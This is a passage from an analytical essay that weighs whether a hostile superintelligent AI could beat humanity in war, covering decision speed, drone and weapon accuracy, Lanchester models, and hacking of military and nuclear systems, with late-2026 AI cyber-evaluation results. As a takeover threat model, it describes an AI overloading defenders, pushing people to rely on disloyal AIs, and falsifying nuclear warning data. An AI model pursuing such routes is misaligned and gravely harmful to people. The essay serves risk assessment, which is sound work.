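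Speed can also make it easier to act on bad information. On the first day, an American missile hit a school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. RUSI's *The Hour That Worked*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, says that the targeting data was about nine years old and that the building had once been part of a military compound. The commentary blames the compressed process for leaving no time to check, though American officials told the *New York Times* that human error was a likelier cause than new technology. Even so, the accident is better evidence against rushing people than against faster thinking, because checking recent satellite images is also mental work, and a fast enough AI could have done it for every target without delaying the strikes.

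### Information and chance

Even a perfect thinker can't predict some things. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, base this objection on chaos theory, the study of systems in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather forecasts, the standard example, are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days they are less accurate than the historical average for the place.

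When errors grow exponentially, even large improvements in measurement extend a forecast relatively little. If an error doubles every d hours, a forecast that starts with error ε stays within a tolerable error E for d × log₂(E/ε) hours. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds about ten doublings, so if errors about a battle doubled every hour, a commander could see only about ten hours further ahead. More thinking wouldn't extend the forecast beyond that, because the missing information isn't in the data.

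Heninger and Johnson say that individual neurons and small networks of them can be chaotic in this sense, and think it likely that chaos makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable. If so, even a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate people precisely over a long period. They don't show that wars are chaotic, though, and they accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable when its exact course isn't. A casino, for example, can't predict one spin of the roulette wheel but can predict its average profit over many spins. They also accept that a superintelligence could be better than people at finding such patterns.

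A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* replied that a capable planner would choose plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. For example, Iran didn't need to foresee which ships would sail or what their captains would do when it closed the Strait of Hormuz, because ships have to use the strait. Chaos matters less to plans like this, but the slower side can use them too.

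A second objection is that prediction is only part of making a decision. Goldfarb and Lindsay divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment (deciding what is worth doing) and action (summarised by Georgia Tech). In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they argue that machine learning makes prediction cheaper, which makes good data and clear judgment more valuable, and that armies may lack both in a war. They therefore expect AI to bring uncertainty and organisational friction. They also expect that enemies will tend to attack the data and judgment that AI relies on (abstract, reprinted in Mind Matters' *Study*, 2022).

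The best tool in the third DASH trial fits the point about data, since it worked so well after its makers had prepared the briefing by hand. The point about judgment applies less well to a superintelligence, because Goldfarb and Lindsay were writing about armies that use AI for predictions while people decide what matters. A hostile superintelligence would have its own goals and be better than people at weighing options. It would still need to know where its enemies were and what they were doing, while those enemies hid, spread false information and destroyed its sensors.

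### Preparing in advance and overloading people

A fast thinker could do much of its thinking before the war. The American attack on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 was planned this way, according to the RUSI commentary. Seven bombers dropped 14 bombs on two underground sites in about 25 minutes, while a second group of aircraft flew out over the Pacific as a decoy. Planners had settled the target, the weapon and the number of bombs over several years, so the lead pilot didn't have to choose them. An AI that thought ten times as fast as people could do ten years of such planning in one year. But it couldn't do ten years of testing in that time, and the Americans relied on repeated test drops to know that the bomb would work. They also had only a few fixed targets, which intelligence agencies had watched for years.

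An AI could also prepare many plans at once and choose among them as events unfolded. Unpredictable human responses would then be less of a problem, since it could have a plan ready for each likely one. But it could carry out only the plans for which it had enough forces in the right places.

The strongest argument for speed is that a fast attacker could create problems more quickly than people could deal with them. A headquarters that can handle ten emergencies an hour can cope with nine indefinitely, but at twelve an hour its backlog grows by two every hour and reaches 48 after a day. The attacker needs to be only slightly faster than the defenders can manage, as long as it has the weapons or other means to keep causing emergencies for long enough.

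Scharre thinks swarms of robots could overload defenders in this way, because people would have to track many separate machines that could attack from several directions at once. He also describes how slowly armies can adapt to a new kind of fighting. In Napoleon's time, soldiers advancing over open ground faced an average of two shots each. By 1916 they faced about 200, and armies needed three and a half years of the First World War to change their tactics properly. People might never catch up with an AI that could change tactics every few weeks, provided it could also make or reprogram the weapons each new tactic required. Scharre thought swarms fighting across a whole battlefield were probably decades away, if they ever came.

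Defenders who are falling behind could let their own AIs make more of the decisions. Chen Hanghui, of the Chinese army's command college, predicts that combat will eventually become so fast that people must hand most decisions to machines. Doing so would remove much of the attacker's speed advantage, but only if the defenders' AIs were loyal. An attacker could therefore use speed to push people into relying on AIs that might not be on their side.

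### Measuring what speed is worth

Researchers could separate speed from the AI's other advantages by changing only how quickly it answers. In a wargame with equal forces, the same model could play against officers at human speed, ten times human speed and a hundred times human speed. Some of the officers should have ordinary automated defences, and all of them should be free to deceive the model and attack its sensors. The organisers could then compare the ratio of losses at each speed. If the AI's ratio stopped improving after the first tenfold increase, physical delays would probably be the limit. If it kept improving, that would be good evidence for the pessimists' premise about speed. The games should cover months as well as hours, because a faster AI might win early battles and then run out of machines.

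Military records could show how much of a real cycle is thinking. For each attack on Iran, the United States could work out how long the target waited for analysis, for approval and for an aircraft, and so measure f. It could also count how many approved targets were waiting each day because no aircraft or missile was available. A long queue would mean that faster planning had already stopped helping. If the queue was short, either Maven had run out of targets or the officers reviewing them had run out of time, and a count of the possible targets nobody had reviewed would be needed to tell which.

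## How much near-perfect aim helps in a war

However fast an AI chose its targets, it would still have to hit them, and pessimists expect its weapons to miss very rarely. How much this would help depends on why attacks fail now. An attacker has to find a target, hit it and do enough damage to destroy it, and better aim improves only the chance of a hit. If F is the chance of finding the target, A the chance of then hitting it and D the chance that a hit destroys it, the chance that an attack works is:

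- F × A × D

Suppose an attacker finds half of its targets, hits 40% of those it finds and destroys half of those it hits. Its chance of destroying any one target is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%. Perfect aim would raise this to 25%, and after that only better searching or bigger warheads would help. In general, perfect aim can multiply an attacker's results by at most 1/A, where A is its current hit rate. In this example, 1/A is 2.5.

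### Why a perfect shot can miss

A rifle bullet takes about 0.4 seconds to travel 300 metres. Someone jogging at three metres a second moves 1.2 metres in that time, more than twice the width of a body. A good marksman therefore aims ahead of the target, and a machine that measured the jogger's speed could do this almost exactly.

The machine can't measure what the jogger will do next. Someone who swerves or speeds up at three metres per second squared during the bullet's 0.4-second flight will end up ½ × 3 × 0.4² = 0.24 metres from the expected spot. That is about half the width of a torso, so the bullet might still hit. But the error grows with the square of the flight time, so if the bullet took a full second to arrive, the error would be 1.5 metres and the shot would miss. The bullet arrives before its own sound, so this protects only people who were already moving unpredictably.

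To be certain of hitting a person at long range, a machine would need to guess their movements correctly or use a weapon that can steer in flight. Guided weapons already exist, and the war in Ukraine provides the best evidence on how much software improves them.

### Small drones in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine use huge numbers of first-person-view drones, which an operator flies into a target using video from the drone's camera. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, says these drones reach their targets about 10–20% of the time. When software on the drone flies the last part of the approach, the rate rises to about 70–80%, and one or two drones can do the work of eight or nine.

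These figures come from interviews with Ukrainian officers and drone makers, and the makers have a product to sell. The gain is smaller when compared with highly skilled pilots, who succeed 30–50% of the time. The software's success rate is 1.4 to 2.7 times theirs.

Much of the improvement from targeting software comes from no longer needing a radio link to the operator. According to CSIS, operators may see the video two or three seconds late, hills can block the radio signal, and jammers can cut it within 200–300 metres of valuable equipment. Once the software has locked onto a target, it no longer needs the signal, so a superintelligence on board would gain no further advantage from removing these obstacles. If the software already hits 75% of the time, perfect aim would add at most a third more hits.

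Aim may have more room to improve against moving vehicles. Two makers told CSIS that their systems could hit vehicles travelling at 64 and 80 kilometres an hour, but Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* says that Ukraine's AI drones can't yet hit moving trucks. Both could be true if the systems work better in tests than at the front.

Hitting a tank doesn't always destroy it either. One widely used system will reach the tank but doesn't reliably hit a weak point, so it may only disable the tank.

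Cheap weapons can also make up for bad aim. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, calculates that the US Army could buy more than 130 of these drones for the price of one Javelin, a guided anti-tank missile. Even if only one drone in ten hit its target, the Army would get about 13 hits for the price of one Javelin. Davis also estimates that an operator could attack an approaching tank six times before it got close enough to shoot back. If each attack had a 15% chance of hitting, at least one would hit in 62% of cases. A skilled operator with a 40% chance per attack would succeed 95% of the time, so perfect aim would mostly reduce the number of drones needed.

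People can buy better aim too. One Ukrainian company sells its guidance module for $50 to $100. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought that year, up from 0.5%, and says this would increase their killing power twelvefold. If guidance made half the drones four times as likely to hit, the same number of drones would score only 2.5 times as many hits, so most of a twelvefold increase would have to come from something else.

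### AI fighter pilots

The simulated dogfight that Scharre described to BBC Science Focus took place in August 2020 at the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Scharre said the AI won 15–0, but DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) and Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that hosted the final, both give the score as 5–0.

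In a DARPA contest, eight teams had less than a year to train software to fly a simulated F-16. The winning program, from Heron Systems, went on to win five dogfights in a row against an experienced Air Force pilot. DARPA credited its success to aggressive and precise manoeuvres. But the simulator gave the software its opponent's exact position, so the contest tested flying and shooting but not finding an enemy. The officer who ran the programme called it a "limited environment". Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) quotes other DARPA officials as saying that AI still had a long way to go before pilots would trust it in combat.

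Tests with real aircraft have since been less lopsided. In September 2023, DARPA and the Air Force flew the X-62A, an F-16 modified so software can fly it, in practice dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, but didn't announce a winner. Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, rode in the X-62A in May 2024 and afterward described the contest as roughly even against a very experienced pilot. He thought the AI would have beaten a less experienced one. In 2025 the Swedish company Saab and the German company Helsing flew a Gripen fighter with an AI that manoeuvred for long-range missile shots and told the pilot when to fire.

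The software has probably improved since those flights, but superhuman gunnery would still matter less in the air than the 2020 result suggests. Fighters now mostly fire guided missiles from long range, so success depends largely on who detects the other aircraft first and whose missiles fly farther.

### The 100-to-1 war

Shulman told Patel that American forces inflicted losses of roughly 100 to 1 in the opening invasions of the two Iraq wars. He credited much of this to weapons that hit their targets instead of landing nearby.

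His ratio is about right for armoured vehicles in 1991. Biddle (1996) reports in *Victory Misunderstood* that VII Corps, the main American ground force, destroyed as many as 1,350 Iraqi tanks and 1,224 armoured troop carriers. It lost no more than 36 armoured vehicles to enemy fire, a ratio of about 70 to 1. At the Battle of 73 Easting, American cavalry destroyed 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles and lost one to Iraqi fire and apparently another to friendly fire. The ratio of deaths is less certain because estimates of Iraqi deaths vary widely.

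The American cavalry hit with 182 of 215 shots, or 85%, in a sandstorm at ranges of up to two kilometres. Perfect aim would have given them only 18% more hits. So if accurate weapons explain the victory, humans already had nearly all the benefit that accuracy could give in that kind of battle.

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist who studies military power, doesn't think technology alone explains the coalition's low losses in the 1991 Gulf War. US Marines fought in tanks designed in the 1960s, without heat-sensing sights or the newest guns, and lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, units with the most modern American tanks have usually lost mock battles against skilled soldiers playing an enemy with Soviet-designed tanks.

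Biddle argues that the Iraqis lost so badly because they made mistakes that American forces could exploit with their technology. They hid their tanks behind piles of loose sand, which didn't stop shells and were visible from thousands of metres away in the flat desert. Their forward lookouts also failed to warn the main force. After weeks of bombing, many crews thought the first explosions were another air raid and stayed in their shelters while the Americans destroyed their empty tanks.

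To test his explanation, Biddle used other researchers' computer simulations of 73 Easting, built from minute-by-minute records of the battle. The researchers had rerun the simulated battle with some Iraqi mistakes corrected or some American advantages removed.

| American advantages | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Heat-sensing sights and control of the air | Exposed tanks, no warning | 2 |
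| Same | None | Almost 50 |
| Same | No warning | 5 |
| Same | Exposed tanks | About 2 |
| Control of the air only | Exposed tanks | 39 |
| Control of the air only | Exposed tanks, no warning | 16 |
| Neither | Exposed tanks, no warning | 40 |
| Both, but with a badly spread-out attack | Exposed tanks, no warning | More than 25 |

When the simulated Iraqis made neither mistake, their losses fell from 86 vehicles to about 30, and the exchange ratio dropped from 43 Iraqi vehicles lost for each American one to about 0.6. The American tanks had the same guns and sights in both versions, but the Iraqi tanks now sat below ground level and came up to fire only when their crews could see an attacker. American sights could pick out a tank in the sandstorm from over 1,600 metres further away than Iraqi ones could, but not a tank hidden below ground level.

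Biddle acknowledges that a simulation is not the same as a real battle. If his is roughly right, good aim does little against an enemy who stays out of sight. But the simulation also supports the pessimists, because a defence that made just one of the two mistakes still collapsed, and the attackers suffered few losses. Biddle concludes that the better the attacker's technology, the more nearly perfect the defence has to be. A superintelligence would be good at finding mistakes, and most people have never learned to dig defensive positions for tanks or for themselves.

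Patel pointed out that a favourable exchange ratio doesn't always win a war. The Taliban and the Vietcong lost more people than the Americans did and still outlasted them. Shulman replied that in both wars the United States could destroy any fixed position it chose, and that law, ethics and concern for its reputation kept it from doing more. A hostile AI might have none of those restraints.

### Hiding from drones

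Biddle (2023) argues in *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* that a similar pattern held in the first 18 months of that war, when armies greatly reduced the effect of new weapons by spreading out, taking cover and concealing themselves. The Lowdown Blog's *Back In the Trenches* (2023) reports that casualties per hundred artillery rounds have risen by only about 0.05 a year since 1914, or about five over a century. It also reports that Russia learned to jam the satellite signals that guide American-made HIMARS rockets, which made them much less accurate.

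Most of the fighting with small drones came later, and it makes his conclusion look less secure. Rob Lee, a former US Marine who has spent time at the front, discusses in ChinaTalk's *Ukraine's Drone War* why drones now cause 80% of casualties. Uncrewed systems also supply 86% of the targeting data that Ukrainian commanders receive, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. *The Dispersion Paradox* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes how Russia responded in 2025 by attacking in groups of four to six, moving at night, hiding soldiers in small holes and giving them camouflage against heat sensors. Ukraine's general staff still put Russian casualties at about 1,200 a day that December. According to a second Small Wars Journal article (2026), spreading out further may soon stop helping, because sensors now detect even very small groups.

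The figure for Russian losses comes from Ukraine, Russia's opponent, and includes the wounded. It doesn't show what better aim contributed, because Ukraine was also building more drones and watching the front more closely. Russia kept attacking despite the losses. Davis doubts that the battlefield will ever become fully transparent, because bad weather, jamming and deception will still hide things.

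Shulman's case rests on finding targets as well as hitting them accurately. He expects AI to get much more out of sensor data, perhaps enough to find hidden nuclear submarines and the trucks that carry mobile missiles. The evidence from Iraq and Ukraine suggests that better detection would help more than better aim.

The losses in Ukraine are still tiny compared with the world's population. At 1,200 casualties a day, an attacker would need 68 years to kill or wound 30 million soldiers. A hostile AI would have to be far more deadly, have far more machines, or some combination of the two.

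### Lanchester's laws

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester described battles with pairs of equations, which military analysts still use. Let H be the number of human soldiers and M the number of machines at a given moment, with H₀ and M₀ the numbers at the start. Suppose first that everyone is in view and in range. Each machine then kills at a steady rate m, however many soldiers are left, and each soldier destroys machines at a steady rate h:

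- dH/dt = −mM
- dM/dt = −hH

Dividing one equation by the other and adding up the losses over the battle gives:

- h(H₀² − H²) = m(M₀² − M²)

Under Lanchester's square law, the two sides wipe each other out when hH₀² = mM₀², where H₀ and M₀ are their starting numbers and h and m are their kill rates per fighter. Because the numbers are squared and the kill rates aren't, each fighter in a force half the size of its opponent has to kill four times as fast to break even.

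Suppose 30 million soldiers, more than all the world's active troops, face robots that each kill 100 times as fast as a soldier. A force of 30 million ÷ √100 = 3 million robots matches the soldiers. If the robots start with 4 million, they win with √(4² − 3²) ≈ 2.6 million left.

The second law is for fights in which each side knows only roughly where the other is. According to The Dupuy Institute (2018), losses then depend on the product of the two forces' sizes, since targets are harder to find when fewer remain:

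- dH/dt = −mHM
- dM/dt = −hHM

Here m and h are kill rates per enemy present. The same steps give h(H₀ − H) = m(M₀ − M), which analysts call the linear law because the force sizes aren't squared. If m is again 100 times h, the robots need only 300,000 to break even.

| Robots at the start | Left if everyone is in view | Soldiers killed per robot lost | Left if both sides must search | Soldiers killed per robot lost |
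|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 0 | 10 | 2.7 million | 100 |
| 4 million | 2.6 million | 22 | 3.7 million | 100 |
| 6 million | 5.2 million | 37 | 5.7 million | 100 |
| 10 million | 9.5 million | 65 | 9.7 million | 100 |

The AI needs fewer robots when both sides are hard to find than when they fight in the open. In the open, all 30 million soldiers can shoot at once, so their numbers count for a great deal. When the soldiers have to search for the robots, they can't concentrate their fire and lose most of that advantage.

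People would do better to hide while keeping the robots in view. Atkinson, Kress and MacKay (2021), in *Targeting, Deployment, and Loss-Tolerance in Lanchester Engagements*, analyse this kind of fight, starting from a 1962 model of guerrilla war. The hidden side takes aimed shots, while the other side fires at random among possible targets, some of them real and others already dead or decoys. Let σ be the share of apparent targets that are real at the start. In the notation used here, the robots break even when:

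- M₀ = H₀ × √(2h/(σm))

With no decoys, σ is 1 and the AI needs 4.2 million robots to win. The 4 million that won easily in the open would lose, and about 3.3 million soldiers would survive. If nine in ten apparent targets were false, the AI would need 13.4 million robots. The model overstates the human side's strength because it assumes that soldiers fight as well from hiding as in the open. A soldier deep in a cellar is hard to kill but destroys few robots.

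All these figures assume that a robot kills 100 times as fast as a soldier, and better aim alone would rarely make it that fast. If the robots had only the fourfold gain that AI guidance gives small drones, they would need 15 million to break even in the open and 7.5 million if both sides had to search. Infantry rifles could gain far more than tank guns or guided drones, since armies fire thousands of bullets for each enemy they hit. But soldiers fire most of those bullets at places where an enemy might be, often just to make the enemy take cover, so much of that gain would also have to come from finding people.

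### What the equations leave out

Lanchester's laws describe one continuous battle in which nobody receives reinforcements. The outcome of a real war would depend heavily on whether the AI could build millions of robots and replace its losses. The equations also put all 30 million soldiers within reach of all the robots from the first minute, although the soldiers would be on several continents. An AI that could move its robots quickly might fight each army separately. Under the square law, 3 million robots fighting 10 million soldiers at a time could win all three battles with about 2.4 million robots left.

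Terrain can have the opposite effect. Atkinson and colleagues describe a 1982 battle in which six Syrian tanks held off 30 Israeli ones on ground that forced the Israelis into a single column. Only the first Israeli tank could fight, so the Syrians had six tanks against one. Robots attacking through mountain passes, tunnels or narrow streets could face the same problem.

Atkinson and colleagues also point out that armies usually give up long before everyone is dead. If the 30 million soldiers stopped fighting after losing 30% of their number, about 2.1 million robots (3 million × √(1 − 0.7²)) would be enough to inflict those losses in the open. Robots wouldn't panic, but soldiers who believed that surrender meant extermination might fight on after losses that would break an ordinary army.

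Missiles and drones don't fit the equations well, because they arrive in bursts and the other side can shoot some of them down. For these weapons, Davis uses equations from the US Navy researcher Wayne Hughes, in which a weaker force can destroy a stronger one if it attacks effectively first. Suppose five launchers find ten enemy launchers that haven't noticed them. Each of the five fires four missiles, each missile has an 80% chance of hitting, and two go to each target. The chance that both miss is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. On average, the five would destroy 9.6 of the ten before any could reply, and perfect aim would raise that only to ten.

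Accurate weapons make it dangerous for either side to gather its forces. Davis expects armies to stay scattered, come together briefly to take an objective, then scatter again. Robots would have to do the same if people could find them and had accurate weapons. *Salvo Combat With Area Fire* (Armstrong, 2015) studies fights in which only one side can aim. That side can make up for being smaller or having worse weapons, but its advantage shrinks as the forces grow.

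Real battles have matched Lanchester's equations poorly. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) tested the laws against daily records of those two Second World War battles. Neither the square law, the linear law nor a third version fitted well. The figures of 3 million and 300,000 therefore help show how numbers, hiding and kill rates interact, but they are not forecasts.

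### Testing aim on its own

Armies could measure the value of aim with the lasers and sensors they already use to record hits in training. In some exercises, a computer could count every shot that one side fires at a visible opponent as a hit, while scoring the other side's shots normally. The other side would be free to dig in, set out decoys and choose when to fight. If perfect aim kept producing loss ratios near 100 to 1 even after the defenders had several days to prepare, that would be strong evidence against Biddle's argument. Organisers should use untrained volunteers as well as professional soldiers, since his simulations suggest that small mistakes can greatly affect the outcome.

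The same exercises would show which of Lanchester's laws is more accurate. The organisers could record how many defenders each attacker hits per hour as the number of defenders falls. If the rate stays level, the attackers aren't limited by how fast they can find people. If it halves whenever the number of defenders halves, the attackers are spending most of their time searching, and better aim won't help them much.

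Ukraine could provide evidence from a real war, because its drone units film their flights. For each type of drone, it could publish how many flights never found a target, how many found one and missed, and how many hit one without destroying it. These counts would give F, A and D directly, but they would need frequent updates, since a new sensor or a better recognition program could change F within months.

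## Whether hacking could disarm humanity

Soldiers who stayed hidden could still lose if their radios, missiles and fuel supplies stopped working. In the boldest version of the argument for an AI victory, the AI disables these systems in nearly every army by hacking. Breaking into one company, or even one defence ministry, would achieve far less. The AI would have to disable most of the forces that could hurt it, all at about the same time and before people started disconnecting their equipment, and keep them disabled until it had won.

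### How long an outage would have to last

A single fault can disable millions of computers. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, leading airlines to cancel thousands of flights. Six days later, CrowdStrike said its software was back online on more than 97% of them. An attacker would choose damage that was harder to repair, and would attack again.

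Suppose each working system lasts L days on average before the AI disables it, and each repair takes T days. In the long run, the share of systems out of action is:

- T/(L + T)

If repairs take a day, an AI trying to keep 90% of systems out of action must disable each one again within about 2 hours 40 minutes of its repair. If repairs take a month, it has more than three days. An attacker therefore gains a great deal from damage that only new parts can fix. Defenders gain from keeping spare equipment and from fixing the security flaw as well as the machine.

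If an AI disabled 90% of the world's nuclear weapons, the rest could still do enormous damage. Suppose 12 missile submarines are at sea and the AI has a 95% chance of disabling each one. If the attempts are independent, it has only a 54% chance of disabling all 12, but if they all depend on the same flaw, the chance is 95%. Countries mostly build their own submarines and software, so humanity should be harder to disarm than any one country. A surviving crew would still need to know what to fire at, though, and the AI's data centres might be in the crew's own country.

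### Which weapons a hacker could reach

| Means of war | What it needs from computers | What a hacker could do | What would probably still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command networks, satellites and logistics | Constant links between many machines | Cut off orders, blind sensors, misdirect supplies | Field radios, couriers, supplies already delivered |
| Guided missiles, drones and modern aircraft | Onboard software, target data and updates | Stop or mislead many weapons through shared software | Weapons that work without a network or recent updates |
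| Nuclear forces | Isolated and often old computers, warning sensors | Delay orders or create false warnings | Submarines at sea, crews following written procedures |
| Rifles, mortars and unguided artillery | Nothing | Nothing directly | All of them, until the ammunition ran out |

In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reported that military testers had found serious weaknesses in nearly all the weapon systems under development between 2012 and 2017. Two testers needed an hour to get into one system and a day to take full control of it. In another case, the developers had fixed only one of the 20 weaknesses found in an earlier test. In 2021 the GAO reviewed five weapons contracts and found that three had no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded them.

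These findings are several years old, but weapons stay in service for decades. The findings show that skilled people can break into a weapon they have been invited to test. An attacker in a war would also have to reach the weapon, which might be switched off in a bunker, and then break into thousands of others.

Keeping systems off the internet makes hacking them harder but doesn't rule it out. Stuxnet, a program that the United States and Israel reportedly wrote, got into an Iranian uranium plant that had no internet connection and wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges. The attack targeted one site and probably took years to prepare.

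Nuclear forces also have several backups. In October 2010 a hardware fault cut off launch crews in Wyoming from 50 nuclear missiles for about 45 minutes, but the Air Force said it could still have launched them from an aircraft. British missile submarines carry a handwritten letter from the prime minister telling the captain what to do if the government no longer exists.

An AI might find it easier to deceive nuclear commanders than to disable their weapons. In 1979 American warning computers displayed a massive Soviet attack because a training program was running on them by mistake. Officers checked radar and satellite data, which showed no attack. An AI that could falsify the warning display and the radar and satellite data at once would be much more dangerous than one that could falsify only the display.

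Nobody can hack a rifle. The Small Arms Survey, a research group in Geneva, estimated that the world had about a billion firearms in 2017, of which armies held 133 million. But soldiers with rifles and no radios, air defences or fuel would be even worse off than the Iraqi tank crews of 1991. The AI could therefore win without disabling the weapons in the last row of the table, if it had forces of its own to send against those soldiers.

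### What AI models could break into by late 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network meant to be its hardest hacking test. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026), the institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, but in December it reported that two had. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took less than 15.4 hours, and the median cost was $168.

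AISI had not planted a way in. The models had no login details and took control of the company's research computers by running experiments and building their own tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the conditions that made this easier. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and some Windows security features were also off. Automated protection was running, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. A setup mistake also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside.

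The simulated network was also small and lacked real users, cloud services and the neglected old machines that make many real networks easier to attack. Peter Haigh, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably get into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves.

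Attacking a million networks would cost about $168 million if every target were as easy as Zero Energy. Finishing in a day would take about 640,000 copies of the model working at the same time, far fewer than the several hundred million that Karnofsky imagines. Armies with alert defenders would be harder targets, so these figures are lower limits. Still, they suggest that labour, which limits human hackers, would not limit an AI much.

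Progress has been fast. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier AISI test network, though AISI reported that it succeeded in only three of ten attempts. Eight months later, the newest model completed the harder network every time.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, gives the model's success rates on tasks involving real software and hardware as 63% for easy tasks, 30% for medium and 39% for hard. The model solved none in the top category, "Elite". If military systems resemble the Elite tasks, they were safe from that model, but the GAO's findings suggest that many of them are easier targets.

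Hacking requires finding a flaw and working out how to use it, and AI has not improved equally at the two. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests, most of them on using flaws, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months). Its advantage at finding flaws was less clear. Organisations with early access reported a far larger number of serious flaws than before, but Anthropic had offered them up to $100 million in computing credits, so some of the increase may have come from more searching.

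One way a model can qualify for OpenAI's highest risk rating, "Critical", is by finding and exploiting serious flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. But the premise about hacking requires an AI to disable nearly all of the important systems, not just many of them.

### A flaw in millions of servers

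October 2026 brought something close to a test of whether one flaw could bring down a large part of the internet. Researchers using AI had found two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Details leaked before the official fix on 21 October. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (2026) reports that Amazon had already seen an attempt to exploit them on 17 October, and that the security company Cloudflare was soon counting millions of attempts.

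The damage was much smaller than many had feared. By the end of October researchers had confirmed the first break-ins. TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026) describes a group that broke into 25 servers, some belonging to organisations linked to the US government. About three weeks after the fix, the consultant Daniel Card still saw no sign of mass exploitation, but he warned in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) that earlier break-ins might still be discovered.

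Defenders caused much of the disruption themselves. London's Metropolitan Police and the Dutch government took services offline as a precaution, and Australia's cybersecurity agency took down the website that carried its advice on the flaws. An attacker might cause much of the paralysis it wanted just by making people afraid to use their computers.

The PHP case is more reassuring about human criminals than about a superintelligence. Attackers had trouble because servers differed, and each attack had to fit its target. That tedious work is easy to assign to hundreds of thousands of AI copies. The Chinese group needed under 15 minutes to take over a server once it had a working method.

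### What hacking has done in real wars

Russia began its 2022 invasion of Ukraine with one of the most successful cyberattacks of any war. About an hour before the troops crossed the border, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat, which the Ukrainian armed forces used. A Ukrainian official called it a huge loss of communications. The attack also cut off remote monitoring of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, although the turbines kept running. Viasat had to send out nearly 30,000 replacement modems, and many customers waited several weeks for service to return. But the Ukrainian army had other ways to communicate and soon had Starlink satellite terminals as well, and Russia failed to take Kyiv.

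In December 2023, hackers knocked out Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile phone company, for several days. About 24 million customers lost service, but Ukraine's security service said the attack had little effect on the army, which didn't rely on Kyivstar. The agency also said the hackers had been inside the company's systems for months.

In *Invisible Digital Front*, Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov (2019) compared the timing of cyberattacks and violence in eastern Ukraine and found that the attacks had little or no effect on the fighting. Hackers on both sides had trouble even responding to events on the battlefield. An Irregular Warfare Initiative analysis of the wars between Russia and Ukraine, Israel and Hamas, and Israel and Iran concluded that hackers had achieved no more than tactical disruption in any of them.

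These records are of human hackers, who need months to prepare and struggle to keep up with a battle. A fast AI with many copies would do better on both points. But hacking also decided so little because armies had spare radios, paper maps and weapons that worked without a network, and the AI would not change that.

American forces have used hacking more effectively against weaker opponents. On 3 January 2026 they cut off power in much of Caracas and interfered with Venezuelan radar while helicopters flew in to capture the president, Nicolás Maduro. Most residents lost power for only a few minutes, but areas near the base where Maduro was staying lost it for up to 36 hours, according to *Cómo fue el ciberataque de Estados Unidos en Venezuela*, a summary of *New York Times* reporting in the Chilean newspaper *La Tercera*. The article attributes the success partly to Venezuela's weak cyber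 defences and worn-out power grid.

Hacking didn't replace weapons even there. Fox News' *Inside the lightning US strike that overwhelmed Venezuela's defenses and seized Maduro* reports that more than 150 aircraft took part and that some fired on the air defences to clear a path for the helicopters.

Hacking may have mattered more for finding Maduro than for disarming his guards. Matishak (2026), in *CIA official touts agency's Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela's Maduro*, quotes the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, as saying that cyber operations made it possible to locate Maduro and seize him within four minutes of landing. Ellis was praising his own agency, but the claim is plausible, since phones and cameras reveal a lot about where people are. An AI that could read most of the world's phones would have much of what the premise about finding its targets requires, even if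 it couldn't stop any tanks.

The opening of the war with Iran in February followed the same pattern on a larger scale. General Dan Caine, the top American officer, said that US Cyber Command was among the "first-movers" and helped disrupt Iranian communications and sensors. RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* suggests that hacking matters most at the start of a campaign, when the attacker controls the conditions and the enemy most needs to coordinate. Uren (2026), in *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran*, also thinks it can have a large effect only for a short time. The Americans still needed nearly 100 hours and a massive effort to gain control of the air, according to The Cipher Brief's *Iran Exposed a New Reality for U.S. Air Power*, and Iran kept firing missiles for weeks.

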